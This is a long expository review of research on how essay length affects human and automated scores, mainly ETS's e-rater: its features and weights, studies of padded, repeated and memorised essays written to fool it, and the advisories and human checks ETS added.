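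### Essays matched for quality

For their second study, an experiment, Fleckenstein and colleagues took essays from the first study that both ETS readers had scored the same and divided them into short (up to 261 words), medium and long (319 words or more). They chose five essays for each combination of length and a score of 2, 3 or 4, 45 in all. Within each length group, the essays at all three scores had almost the same number of words.

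The judges were 84 trainee teachers at a university in northern Germany who had never scored essays of this kind. Each got nine essays, one from every combination, and 15 minutes to look through them before scoring them with the TOEFL guide. Because length and expert score were unrelated in this set, the researchers reasoned that any effect of length on the trainees' scores would be bias.

The trainees distinguished good essays from poor ones much as the experts had. But they gave higher scores to the shorter essays, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

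| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

Fleckenstein and colleagues found that short essays scored an average of 0.41 of a point higher than long ones. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the gap was only about 0.3 of a standard deviation. They report a much larger effect size for length, *d* = 0.94, which would usually mean a gap of almost a full standard deviation. This figure matches a conversion from the *F* statistic, which is larger when judges are consistent with one another, so a small difference that most of them share can produce a large *d*.

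It's also unclear whether the judges or the experts were biased. The researchers matched the essays on expert scores, which may already include a bonus for length. If they do, a long essay with a 3 must be worse in other ways than a short essay with a 3, and an unbiased judge would prefer the short one. The size of the gap is consistent with this. In the first study, expert scores rose by about 0.3 of a point for 82 extra words. If that increase was entirely bias, unbiased judges would show a gap of 0.41 when the long essays had about 115 more words than the short ones. That difference is realistic because the cut-offs for the two groups were 58 words apart and most essays were well beyond them.

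A uniform bonus for length doesn't fully explain why the trainees preferred the short essays, because their preference varied with the experts' score. It was 0.84 of a point for essays the experts had scored 2, but only 0.19 for those scored 3 or 4. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that many language teachers think of good writing as avoiding mistakes, and a long, weak essay contains more of them. The selection of essays may also have contributed. Only 15 of the 1,308 available essays were both long and scored 2, and a long essay that two experts still score 2 probably has a serious flaw.

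The researchers think it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained readers. They conclude that rewarding length is at least partly an appropriate rule of thumb and that teachers might benefit from using it. Their argument overestimates the value of training, because training can teach readers a shared bias, and the studies by Barkaoui and Attali give no sign that experience makes readers rely less on length.

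The trainees may also have applied the standards of a different kind of writing. Students usually get closer to 90 minutes than 30 for German exam essays, and language classes also teach them to write emails, which should be short. However, two earlier studies found that teachers gave longer texts higher grades. One of them, Birkel and Birkel (2002), compared short, medium and long texts with few or many spelling errors. Teachers as a group therefore don't seem to consistently prefer shorter texts.

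### Padding the same text

Kobrin and colleagues proposed an experiment in which readers score essays that differ only in length, which would avoid the problem of matching. In 2020 Fleckenstein and colleagues wrote that the field still needed such an experiment. The closest recent equivalent used peer reviews of scientific papers instead of student essays.

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference. They took ten reviews, each of a different paper, and wrote a longer version of each without adding useful content. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This padding raised the average length from 268 words to 755. The researchers then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to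 rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The participants had not seen the reviews before and were not told that the experiment was about length.

The padded reviews scored 0.56 of a point higher on a seven-point scale. The difference was somewhat smaller, at 0.39 of a point, among reviewers who also supervised other reviewers at the conference, though there were only 124 of them. Participants also rated four specific qualities on a five-point scale, and padding raised the rating for coverage by 0.83 of a point, constructiveness by 0.37, substantiation by 0.31 and understanding by 0.25. Coverage may have risen because a review that repeats the abstract and spells out every rating can look as if it deals with more of the paper. It's harder to explain why copied text would make a reviewer's claims seem better supported.

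This is strong evidence that length itself can raise a human judge's score, even when the judge is an expert and the extra words are useless. Later researchers have adopted the method for testing automatic measures of review quality. *WarrantScore* (2026), for example, used a set of 1,000 reviews with longer, nearly identical versions to check whether such measures give both versions similar scores.

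In the trial, adding 487 words of padding to a review raised its score by about half a point out of seven. On the SAT, an essay with 100 more words tended to score about 0.65 of a point higher on the six-point scale. The comparison is rough because reviews differ from essays, and the first hundred words of padding may count for more than the next few hundred. But if essay readers respond to padding roughly as these reviewers did, most of the advantage of longer SAT essays came from what candidates wrote in the extra space.

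## How length entered e-rater's scores

The effect of length is easier to trace in ETS's e-rater than in other programs fitted to readers' scores. Even Perelman, a critic of e-rater, acknowledges that ETS has disclosed more about its formula than rival companies have about theirs. ETS began using e-rater in February 1999. It scored essays for the GMAT, the business-school admissions test, and for Criterion, a web service that gives students feedback on their writing. In the first version, length affected scores through other features. A 2004 version used word count directly, and a 2006 version dropped it but kept two features that together approximate it.

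### The first versions

E-rater originally measured more than 60 features of an essay, and about 50 by version 1.3. ETS fitted a separate formula for each essay topic, using at least 265 essays that human readers had already scored. It used stepwise regression, which adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the prediction of readers' scores, and stops when another would help too little. The formula usually had 8 to 12 features. Because the only criterion was how well the formula predicted readers' scores, a feature could raise scores on one topic and lower them on another.

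E-rater predicted readers' scores well. *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (Burstein and Chodorow) reports average agreement of about 92%, both between two readers and between a reader and e-rater. This was almost certainly adjacent agreement, since ETS later put version 1.3's exact agreement on GMAT essays at 51 to 54%. For 270 essays from ETS's Test of Written English, *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005) lists a correlation of 0.75 between e-rater's scores and readers' scores, and 0.69 between the readers' own scores.

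Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, examined how much of this success came from length. They compared two versions, e-rater99 and e-rater01, on TOEFL essays and measured how much of the variance in readers' scores each explained beyond what length explained. E-rater99 added very little. It could still correlate with readers' scores at 0.75 because length alone can correlate that strongly. In a later set of TOEFL essays, the correlation between length and readers' scores was 0.82.

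E-rater01 did significantly better and depended less on length. Chodorow and Burstein attribute this to its greater use of measures of topical content and of vocabulary complexity and diversity. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, the study also found that readers responded to characteristics of the writing that did not affect the automated score.

A program that rewards length could raise a group's scores just because its members write longer essays. Chodorow and Burstein also compared candidates whose native languages were Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. Scores from e-rater01 and the human readers showed the same pattern of differences among the three groups, even when the researchers controlled for length, so length doesn't explain why the program reproduced that pattern. We can't judge from this comparison whether the differences were fair, because the readers' scores were the standard.

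### Counting words openly

When ETS redesigned the program, Attali and Burstein (2004) reported in *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* that some features in version 1.3 implicitly measured length. Counting particular kinds of words could have this effect, because a longer essay will contain more of almost any kind of word. Bennett and Ben-Simon mention that the first version counted auxiliary subjunctives (verbs such as "would" and "might").

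Attali and Burstein measured several features relative to the number of words and made the word count a separate feature, with a weight they chose themselves. They wanted to confine the influence of length to that one feature so that they could limit it.

They tested the new version on almost 18,000 essays by American school students, GMAT candidates and TOEFL candidates. Length correlated with the average of two readers' scores at between 0.71 and 0.83, depending on the grade or test, so it accounted for 50 to 69% of the variance in those scores. They called length the most important single predictor among the features a computer can measure.

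Length was also a stable trait of the writer. Almost 2,000 of the school students wrote two essays, and the lengths of the two correlated at 0.56. One reader's scores on the two essays correlated at 0.50, and e-rater's at 0.60. This gives some support to the view that length reflects fluency, but a trait can be stable without being part of writing ability, and handwriting size is probably one example.

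An ordinary regression would have given the word count a large weight. Attali and Burstein instead fixed the word count's share of the total weight at various levels and measured how well e-rater's scores agreed with human readers' scores on GMAT essays. Candidates write an "argument" essay, which criticises someone else's flawed reasoning, and an "issue" essay, which gives their own view. The table shows kappa, apparently the unweighted kind, which counts only exact matches as agreement.

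| Weight of word count | Argument essays | Issue essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Version 1.3, for comparison | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Adding the word count helped a little, but raising its weight above 20% made almost no further difference. The program did surprisingly well without the word count, given that length was the best single predictor. Perhaps the other eleven features measured the qualities that make long essays good. Or they may have already contained most of the information about length, in which case length influenced scores through them as well as through the word count. The feature definitions that Attali and Burstein published help to decide between these explanations.

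### The features of version 2

By 2006 Attali and Burstein had removed the word count and a measure of how varied an essay's words were. They wrote that they had taken great care to make the ten remaining measures relatively independent of length. The next table lists these ten measures, with figures from the 2004 version, which defined them slightly differently. The correlations are with readers' scores, signed so that a positive number means better writing goes with a higher score. The weights are averages across tests and grades, before a word count was added.

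| Feature | What the program measures | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Rate of errors such as faulty agreement | 0.16 | 6% |
| Usage | Rate of errors such as wrong words | 0.20 | 3% |
| Mechanics | Rate of spelling and punctuation errors | 0.34 | 9% |
| Style | Rate of repeated words, passives and very long or short sentences | 0.55 | 10% |
| Organisation | Number of expected parts, such as main points | 0.65 | 26% |
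| Development | Average length of the parts | 0.17 | 14% |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are | 0.50 | 8% |
| Word length | Average letters per word | 0.32 | 10% |
| Closest score level | Score whose essays use the most similar words | 0.22 | 4% |
| Match with top essays | Similarity of words to those in the best essays | 0.32 | 4% |

The 2004 paper used "development" for what the 2006 paper calls "organisation", and "average element length" for what the 2006 paper calls "development". This section uses the 2006 names.

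#### Error rates and the extra error

Criterion's software finds many grammatical errors by looking for pairs of neighbouring words, or parts of speech, that are much rarer in edited English than expected. A long essay contains more errors than a short one of the same quality, so e-rater divides the number of errors by the number of words.

Many essays have no errors of a given kind, so the error rates cluster at zero. To spread them out, Attali and Burstein added 1 to every error count before dividing by essay length, and then took the logarithm. They noted that this gives a short error-free essay a higher error rate than a long one. Essays that contain errors are affected in the same way, but to a lesser extent.

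| Words | Errors | Real errors per 100 words | Errors per 100 words after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 400 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 11.00 |
| 400 | 40 | 10 | 10.25 |

An error-free 400-word essay therefore gets a quarter of the error rate of an error-free 100-word essay. If both essays have ten errors per 100 words, the longer one has almost no advantage.

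How much this matters depends on how many errors a typical essay has. The 2004 essays averaged 264 words. At their average error rates, an essay of that length would have about 1.3 grammar errors, 0.7 usage errors, and 7 mechanics errors. The extra error therefore affects the grammar and usage features a lot and the mechanics feature only a little. Grammar and usage don't have much weight in the score, so the total bonus for length is modest.

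Some of that bonus is reasonable, because a long essay without errors is better evidence of a careful writer than a short one. Someone who makes errors at random, averaging one every 200 words, has about a 61% chance of writing 100 words without an error but only a 14% chance of writing 400. The correction accounts for this only crudely.

#### Matching the vocabulary of scored essays

Two features compare an essay's words with those in essays that people have already scored on the same topic. The program first gives each word in the essay a weight:

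(F / M) × log(N / n)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the essay, and M is the number of times the essay's most frequent word occurs. N is the number of scored sample essays, and n is the number of them that contain the word. Suppose a word occurs twice in an essay whose most frequent word occurs eight times. If 50 of 400 sample essays contain the word, its weight is 0.25 × log 8, or 0.52. If 200 of them contain it, its weight is only 0.17. A word found in every sample essay has a weight of zero. The program also leaves out some common words such as "the".

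E-rater also weights the words in the pooled sample essays at each score from 1 to 6, then calculates how similar the new essay's weights are to those of each pool. This similarity, called a cosine, is 1 if the words have the same relative weights and 0 if the two texts share no weighted words. Suppose the six cosines, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.11. The new essay is then closest to the essays that scored 4, and its cosine with the top-scoring essays is 0.11.

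A cosine depends on the proportions of words, so doubling the count of every word does not change it. But a short essay can contain only a few of the words in a large pool, so longer essays will usually match the pool better, as with Larkey and Croft's word-based classifiers.

Features that measure topical content play a small part in the score, with 8% of the weight in the 2004 figures and an average of 15% in the 2006 version. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2008 study by Shermis and colleagues in which content accounted for only 1 to 6% of the variance in Criterion's scores. This is awkward for ETS, because Chodorow and Burstein had partly credited these measures with making e-rater01 less dependent on length.

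#### From features to a score

The features have different units, so the program standardises them by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It multiplies the results by the weights and adds them up. With the weights above, an essay that is one standard deviation above average in organisation, and average in everything else, gets a total of 0.26. The program then rescales the totals so that their average and spread match those of a single human reader.

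ETS could set the weights by regression or by expert judgment. One set of weights for every topic in a test did about as well as a separate set for each topic. Using a single set makes the scoring easier to explain, but also easier for writers to learn. Page had argued that nobody could coach a writer on thirty or forty variables at once, but version 2 had ten, and two of them had about 40% of the weight.

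### How the word count returns

Those two features, organisation and development, depend on software that divides an essay into parts. ETS trained it on essays in which people had marked the introductory material, thesis, main points, supporting ideas and conclusion. A part is an unbroken run of sentences with the same label. If a writer follows one supporting sentence with another, the second lengthens the part rather than starting a new one.

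Organisation reflects how many of the expected parts an essay has. The 2004 version of the program counted a thesis, a conclusion, up to three main points and a supporting idea directly after each main point, for a maximum of eight. Development is the average number of words in a part. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives the essay's word count.

| Essay | Parts | Average length | Words | Log of parts | Log of average length | Log of words |
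|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 | 250 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 5.52 |
| B | 8 | 50 | 400 | 2.08 | 3.91 | 5.99 |
| C | 5 | 80 | 400 | 1.61 | 4.38 | 5.99 |

Essays B and C are each 150 words longer than essay A. E-rater credits the extra length under organisation in essay B and under development in essay C.

The match with the word count is exact only if every part counts towards organisation. An essay with ten parts of 50 words has 500 words, but if only eight of its parts count, it gets the same values as essay B. Once no more parts count, extra words help only if they make the parts longer. In the 2004 study, though, the match was close on average. The essays had about 5 counted parts averaging 47.3 words each, which gives 237 words, compared with an actual average of 264.

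Bennett and Ben-Simon instead describe development as the average length of a part as a proportion of the whole essay. That would remove most of the effect of length, because five equal parts each make up 20% of an essay however long it is. But an average of 47.3 can't be a proportion, so the 2004 version must have used the number of words.

The logarithms matter because e-rater adds its features together, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If e-rater uses them and weights organisation and development equally, the two features add up to the logarithm of the word count. Attali and Burstein's 2006 description mentions logarithms only for the error rates, but their statistics suggest that they used them here too. Average development is between 3 and 4 in that paper, down from 47.3 in 2004, and the natural logarithm of 47.3 is 3.86. Average organisation is between 1 and 2, which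 would fit the natural logarithm of about five parts, 1.61. With a logarithm, as with the fourth root in Page's later formula, each additional word still raises the score, but by less than the word before.

#### How much extra words are worth

Development has the second-largest weight in the table of features, even though on its own it hardly predicts readers' scores, with a correlation of 0.17. Style has a correlation of 0.55 but a weight of only 10%.

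The likely reason is that an essay's parts can be long either because the essay is long or because it has few parts. Average part length therefore predicts the score poorly on its own, but better once the number of parts is known, because the two together give the word count. This pattern would appear if readers' scores followed total length, but also if readers wanted several points and a full explanation of each, so it doesn't show whether they were rewarding length for its own sake.

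The 2004 figures allow a rough estimate of what extra words are worth when the formula has no separate word count. Take an essay with five parts of 47 words each, and add 47 words:

- If they form a new supporting idea that the program counts, organisation rises by one part, or 0.42 of a standard deviation. With a weight of 26%, this adds about 0.11 to the weighted total.
- If the writer spreads them over the existing parts, development rises by 9.4 words, or 0.36 of a standard deviation. With a weight of 14%, this adds about 0.05.

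Giving the word count a weight of 20% would add another 0.07 in both cases and shrink the other two contributions by a fifth. Removing the word count from the formula therefore reduced the credit for extra words without eliminating it. A writer who uses those words to support a point deserves some credit, but neither feature measures how good the support is.

*A Developmental Writing Scale*, a 2008 paper by Attali and Powers of ETS, used e-rater's features to track how writing develops from 4th to 12th grade. According to Perelman, they found that organisation and development correlated so strongly with the number of words that they could replace both with the word count.

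In another ETS report, *Evaluating the Construct-Coverage of the e-rater Scoring Engine AES*, Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff (2009) drew on Attali and Powers's analyses. They concluded that e-rater's features captured low-level aspects of an essay, such as sentence complexity, vocabulary and conventions. They recommended developing measures of content and organisation, although e-rater already had a feature called organisation.

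### The developers' defence and Perelman's criticism

A word count alone could agree with human readers almost as well as another reader does, so Attali and Burstein did not claim that agreement with readers proved e-rater valid.

Their own data on tenth-grade essays support this. One reader's scores had a standard deviation of 1.32, and the average of two readers' scores had one of 1.23. Averaging narrows the spread more when readers disagree more, so if both readers' scores were equally spread out, the two sets of scores would have correlated at 2 × (1.23/1.32)² − 1, or about 0.74. Length correlated with the average at 0.79, which corresponds to 0.79 × 1.23/1.32 with a single reader, also about 0.74, so a word count would have predicted one reader's scores as well as another reader's scores did.

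A fitted formula like PEG's can agree with a reader more closely than a second reader does, because it can average out individual readers' quirks. Attali and Burstein also argued that no program could do this. In their own results, e-rater agreed with a reader at least as well as another reader did in every group except the GMAT argument essays.

Attali and Burstein preferred to compare a student's scores on different essays. In the 2006 study, e-rater's scores on two essays correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the average of two readers. They then estimated how closely e-rater's and readers' scores would correlate if neither contained random error. This estimate is the correlation between e-rater's score on one essay and a reader's score on the other, divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The 2004 figures give 0.51 / √(0.60 × 0.50), or 0.93, and the 2006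 study reported 0.97. They took this as evidence that e-rater and human readers measure almost the same thing.

This is a better test than agreement on a single essay, but they did not apply it to length alone. Length has a reliability of 0.56, so it would also reach 0.93 if its correlation with a reader's score on the student's other essay were 0.49. Without knowing that correlation, we can't tell whether a length-only program would fail the test. Even a perfect result would show only that e-rater measures what readers reward, which may include length.

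Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, provides stronger evidence for the defence. He compared e-rater's usual scores with scores that weighted every feature equally. The equally weighted scores were just as reliable but had a significantly lower correlation with length. Both versions reproduced the differences between countries and between topics in human readers' scores.

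Equal weights in a ten-feature formula would reduce the combined share of organisation and development from about 40% to 20%. Attali's result suggests that ETS could weaken the link between scores and essay length without making the scores less consistent. The new scores might agree less well with readers' scores, though, because the usual weights are chosen to predict them.

Bennett and Ben-Simon asked two committees of writing experts to weight e-rater's features for essays by 8th-grade students. The committees' initial weights were closer to each other than to the weights from regression. One committee never saw the regression weights, and scores based on its choices correlated less with readers' scores, and matched them exactly much less often, than scores based on the regression weights did. The experts and readers apparently valued different things, though this result alone doesn't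 show that they differed over length.

Changing the weights also affects which candidates benefit. Attali and Burstein mention unpublished work by Attali in which TOEFL candidates from Asia scored higher on organisation than other candidates, but lower on grammar, usage and mechanics. Giving organisation less weight would tend to lower the scores of candidates from Asia relative to everyone else's.

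Perelman thinks the problem goes beyond the weights. He argues that e-rater treats length as development, but that "a horde of rambling unconnected sentences does not develop an idea". He also criticises the features that reward long and rare words, because guides to English prose usually recommend short, familiar ones. He thinks e-rater counts words precisely but errors imperfectly, and that its score is largely a function of length.

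He is right that development, despite its name, is an average word count. His account of organisation is less accurate. He writes that the program usually treats a paragraph as one part, but a sample essay in Attali and Burstein's paper has several labelled parts in one paragraph. An essay must also contain the right kinds of parts in the right order to get full credit, so organisation measures something besides length, even if it is only how closely the essay follows a five-paragraph plan.

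The whole score is "largely a function of length" in the sense that length predicts it well, because length also predicts the readers' scores that ETS used to set e-rater's weights. But about 60% of the weight in the 2004 figures belongs to features other than organisation and development, and most of those are less closely related to length. A long essay full of errors would lose marks on several of them. Neither side's statistics measure how much a writer could gain by deliberately adding words, because the essays came from people who were, as far as anyone knew, trying to write well. ETS has continued to list organisation and development among the features e-rater uses.

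## Padded, repeated and memorised essays submitted to e-rater

While ETS was considering e-rater for the GRE, the admissions test for graduate schools, it studied what writers could gain by exploiting the program. The GRE, like the GMAT at the time, had an issue essay and an argument essay. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to write essays that e-rater would score wrongly.

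### Writing to fool the program

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research, summarises the study. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing tests. They received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. The researchers gave each writer two topics and asked for one essay on each that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. The writers also had to explain why they expected the error.

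Two trained readers scored every essay with the usual GRE guide, from 1 to 6, with a 0 for off-topic essays. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer was trying to do. The researchers compared e-rater's score with the average of the readers' scores. The writers submitted 63 essays and made predictions for 54 of them.

| | Written to score too high | Written to score too low |
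|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| E-rater erred in the predicted direction | 26 (87%) | 10 (42%) |
| It erred by at least one point | 20 | 6 |
| It erred by at least two points | 8 | 3 |
| It erred by three points or more | 3 | 0 |

The writers found it much easier to get an undeserved high score from e-rater than an undeserved low one, and the largest gaps between e-rater and human scores came from repetition. Some writers repeated the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph but slightly changed the first sentence, added a few new key words and reordered the remaining sentences. Rambling or illogical essays could also score well if they used relevant words and complex sentences.

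In a statement opposing machine scoring, NCTE (2013), the American association of English teachers, notes that e-rater gave a 6 to some essays that human readers scored very low. Some of these had repeated paragraphs, and others used key phrases from the question but just agreed with it instead of analysing it. E-rater underrated other essays, including some with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

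Repetition probably worked because early versions of e-rater counted particular kinds of words, and pasting in a paragraph again raises those counts. The repeated paragraph doesn't change the proportions of the words, so the essay matches the topic's vocabulary as well as it did before.

Some of the smaller gaps may not have been caused by tricks. In a companion study of ordinary GRE essays, the same ETS researchers found that e-rater gave fewer very high and very low scores than readers did. A program that keeps its scores near the middle will overrate most bad essays, even those not written to fool it, but that can't explain a 6 for a repeated paragraph.

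In the companion study, e-rater scored ordinary essays within a point of the readers 93% of the time, and the readers were within a point of each other 99% of the time. On essays written to fool e-rater, its agreement with the readers fell to 65%, and the readers' agreement with each other fell to 92%. The readers' scores on these essays still correlated with each other at 0.82, but e-rater's correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37.

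The experts had a description of the program to work from, so the results don't indicate how often e-rater would fail in a real examination. The gaps between e-rater's scores and readers' scores also don't measure how many points repetition added, because the researchers didn't compare padded essays with shorter versions of the same essays. But the study confirmed the defensive objection, which Page had only partly answered, that a program might work only on essays written in good faith. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not score accurately if a high-stakes test used it alone.

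### Shell language

A candidate who expects a person to read the essay can't paste in the same paragraph five times, but can pad it more safely with stock phrases. For example, "Although this argument may seem convincing at first, a closer look reveals several serious flaws" would fit almost any GRE argument essay. ETS researchers call this shell language because it forms the outside of an argument, and the writer still has to supply the content.

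Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, tested a program for detecting shell language. They ran it on more than 200,000 GRE essays, checked its results against the judgments of two scoring experts and concluded that it worked well. They then used it to choose essays for rescoring and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores.

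The rescored essays got lower scores than before, which Bejar and colleagues attributed to leniency in the original scoring. This makes it harder to rule out a small effect of shell language. Comparing the two sets of scores might also miss the effect if the new readers were as susceptible to shell language as the original ones.

Still, the result is more reassuring than that of the peer-review experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, in which padding raised ratings. Padding may sway GRE readers less because they score many essays on the same topic and keep seeing the same phrases.

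Shell language may have more effect on e-rater. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a blog post for teachers, discusses an ETS study of shell text in GRE essays. According to the post, human raters treated the text neutrally, but e-rater had not been trained to recognise it and might be giving it too much credit. The post is a weak source, and it reports no measured effect.

The way ETS set up e-rater for the GRE makes that plausible. ETS preferred a generic formula, which uses the same weights for every topic and leaves out the two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the topic. Without those features, a grammatical stock sentence can add as much to the score as a sentence about the topic. In a study that Wendler and Bridgeman include, adding the two features to formulas fitted to each topic raised the correlation with a reader's scores from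 0.76 to 0.79 on argument essays and from 0.79 to 0.80 on issue essays. The researchers concluded that readers hadn't given content much weight either.

### The score gap for mainland China

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared e-rater's GRE scores with readers' scores by gender, ethnicity and country. For most groups the averages were almost the same. The main exception was mainland China, where issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from readers, a gap of 0.45 of a point, or about 0.60 of a standard deviation. Perelman describes the gap as over half a point, apparently mistaking the figure in standard deviations for one in points.

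ETS researchers found the same gap in issue essays from July 2009 to February 2010. The next table compares mainland China with four other places where candidates took the test, using figures from Wendler and Bridgeman.

| Place | Essays | Readers' average | E-rater's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
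| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |

Bridgeman and his co-authors suggested that memorised text might be the cause. Coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorise large chunks of generic, grammatical prose. A reader who recognises such a passage as somewhat off topic may give it a low score, but e-rater would reward its grammar and structure.

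Two findings support this explanation. Taiwan had almost no gap despite sharing a language with mainland China, so the cause is probably something other than language, such as coaching. The gap was also smaller on argument essays, where prepared text is harder to fit in because the essay has to criticise a particular piece of reasoning.

Perelman proposes that undetected grammatical errors may contribute to the gap. ETS's Criterion service correctly identifies only about 40% of errors with articles ("a" and "the"), which Mandarin speakers often find difficult, so a group that makes many such errors would lose too few marks. But Taiwan, where Mandarin is also the main language, had no noticeable gap, and neither did Japan or Korea, whose languages also lack articles. Article errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless candidates from mainland China made far more of them.

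Another explanation is that e-rater measures some features correctly but gives them the wrong weight. On the issue task, candidates from mainland China wrote longer essays than candidates overall, with better organisation scores and more sophisticated vocabulary, but also more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. ETS had five experts rescore 90 of these issue essays and 313 argument essays from three groups with score gaps. It chose the essays on which e-rater and readers disagreed most. The researchers concluded that e-rater penalised language errors too little, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content. Because the review used extreme cases, it is weaker evidence of how often e-rater makes these mistakes than of what kinds it can make.

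Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, add that human readers seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A reader might decide, for example, that an essay whose errors obscure its meaning can't get more than a 3, however long it is, but in e-rater's weighted sum, length can make up for those errors.

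Under the 2004 weights in the previous section, an essay could make up for poor grammar, usage and mechanics with good organisation and development. The first three features together had 18% of the weight, and the other two had 40%. An essay one standard deviation worse than average on each of the first three, one standard deviation better on each of the other two, and average on everything else would lose 0.18 and gain 0.40, so it would score above average. The GRE formula had its own weights, but any weighted sum lets strong features offset weak ones.

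Memorisation and length are compatible explanations, because a candidate who has memorised several paragraphs can write a longer and better-organised essay. Such a candidate may make most of their errors in the sentences they compose on the day. A direct test would compare essays with and without memorised text by candidates from the same place.

### Advisories and other filters

An advisory automatically flags an essay as unusual and unsuited to machine scoring. ETS added advisories for repetition because of the 2001 study. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions of the program send such essays to human raters without an e-rater score. Perelman lists other advisories for essays that are off topic, restate the question, are too short or too long, or have a structure the program can't analyse. One way to detect an off-topic essay is to check how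 much its vocabulary overlaps with the question's.

The best evidence on how well the advisories work comes from ETS's evaluation of e-rater for the GRE, which used more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. Wendler and Bridgeman report that the combined advisories for repetition, irrelevance, unusual length and excessive problems caught 96% of the issue essays that readers had scored 0, and 93% of such argument essays. The advisories sent only about 1% of all issue essays and 3% of all argument essays for a second human score, so they caught most of the zero-scored essays without flagging many others.

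But an essay with a score of 0 is usually easy to recognise, because it may not address the topic at all. Bridgeman and his co-authors described memorised essays as somewhat off topic, but not enough to get a 0. The test also leaves out padded essays that readers would score 2 or 3. The figures therefore suggest that the advisories catch most essays that deserve a 0, but they don't show whether the advisories catch padding or memorised passages.

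An advisory for length can't do much about padding because many long essays are good. E-rater originally accepted essays of up to 800 words. During the evaluation, most of the essays over the limit had between 800 and 1,000 words. Of these, 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays had received a 6. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words, which stopped e-rater from rejecting strong essays but also gave candidates more room for padding.

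To detect memorised text, ETS developed software that finds passages closely resembling another candidate's essay. This should work best when several candidates have memorised the same text, and less well when a candidate has memorised something they wrote themselves.

To discourage general, memorised answers, ETS also began attaching more specific instructions to the essay topics. Two candidates might see the same argument, but one would have to examine its unstated assumptions and the other explain what questions need answers before anyone follows its recommendation. In a trial with 17,356 essays, e-rater agreed with human readers about as well under these instructions as it had before.

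The trial's results don't show that e-rater could tell whether a candidate had followed the instructions. The trial used one generic formula for all the argument essays and another for all the issue essays. If neither formula included a measure of the task, the same essay would have received the same score even if the candidate had been given different instructions. With the new instructions, a human reader therefore has to notice when an essay answers a different question.

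### A human reader beside the program

When ETS introduced e-rater for the GRE in 2008, it kept human readers. Two of its researchers, Monaghan and Bridgeman, had conceded in 2005 that well-constructed nonsense could fool an automated system, but argued that a human reader would catch it. ETS could either average e-rater's score with a reader's or use e-rater only to check the reader's score.

Bridgeman compared scoring methods using 5,950 candidates who took the GRE writing test twice. He measured how often scores from one sitting came within half a point of the candidate's final score from the other, which was based on at least four human readings. The rate was 72.9% with one reader per essay and 76.6% with two. It was 75.5% with one reader and e-rater as a check, and 77.7% when the reader's score was averaged with e-rater's.

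Averaging was therefore slightly more accurate overall, but it would have carried half of e-rater's error into the final score. For issue essays from mainland China, that would have meant about 0.22 of a point. ETS chose the check, which works like this:

1. One reader scores the essay. If e-rater's score is within half a point, the reader's score stands. This amounts to requiring exact agreement once e-rater's score is rounded.
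2. If the gap is larger, a second reader scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two readers' scores.
3. If the readers differ by more than a point, another reader scores it.

ETS expected that about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would still need more than one reader, so the check would avoid more than half of the second readings. ETS found no worrying differences between groups in its simulations, and Ramineni and Williamson report that the method kept the score gaps from harming candidates' results.

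The check can also compensate for some bias in the program. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) introduced a bias to simulate training e-rater on less able candidates. The check then sent between 5% and 8% more essays for further reading, while agreement on the overall writing score improved, which is plausible because more essays got a second human score.

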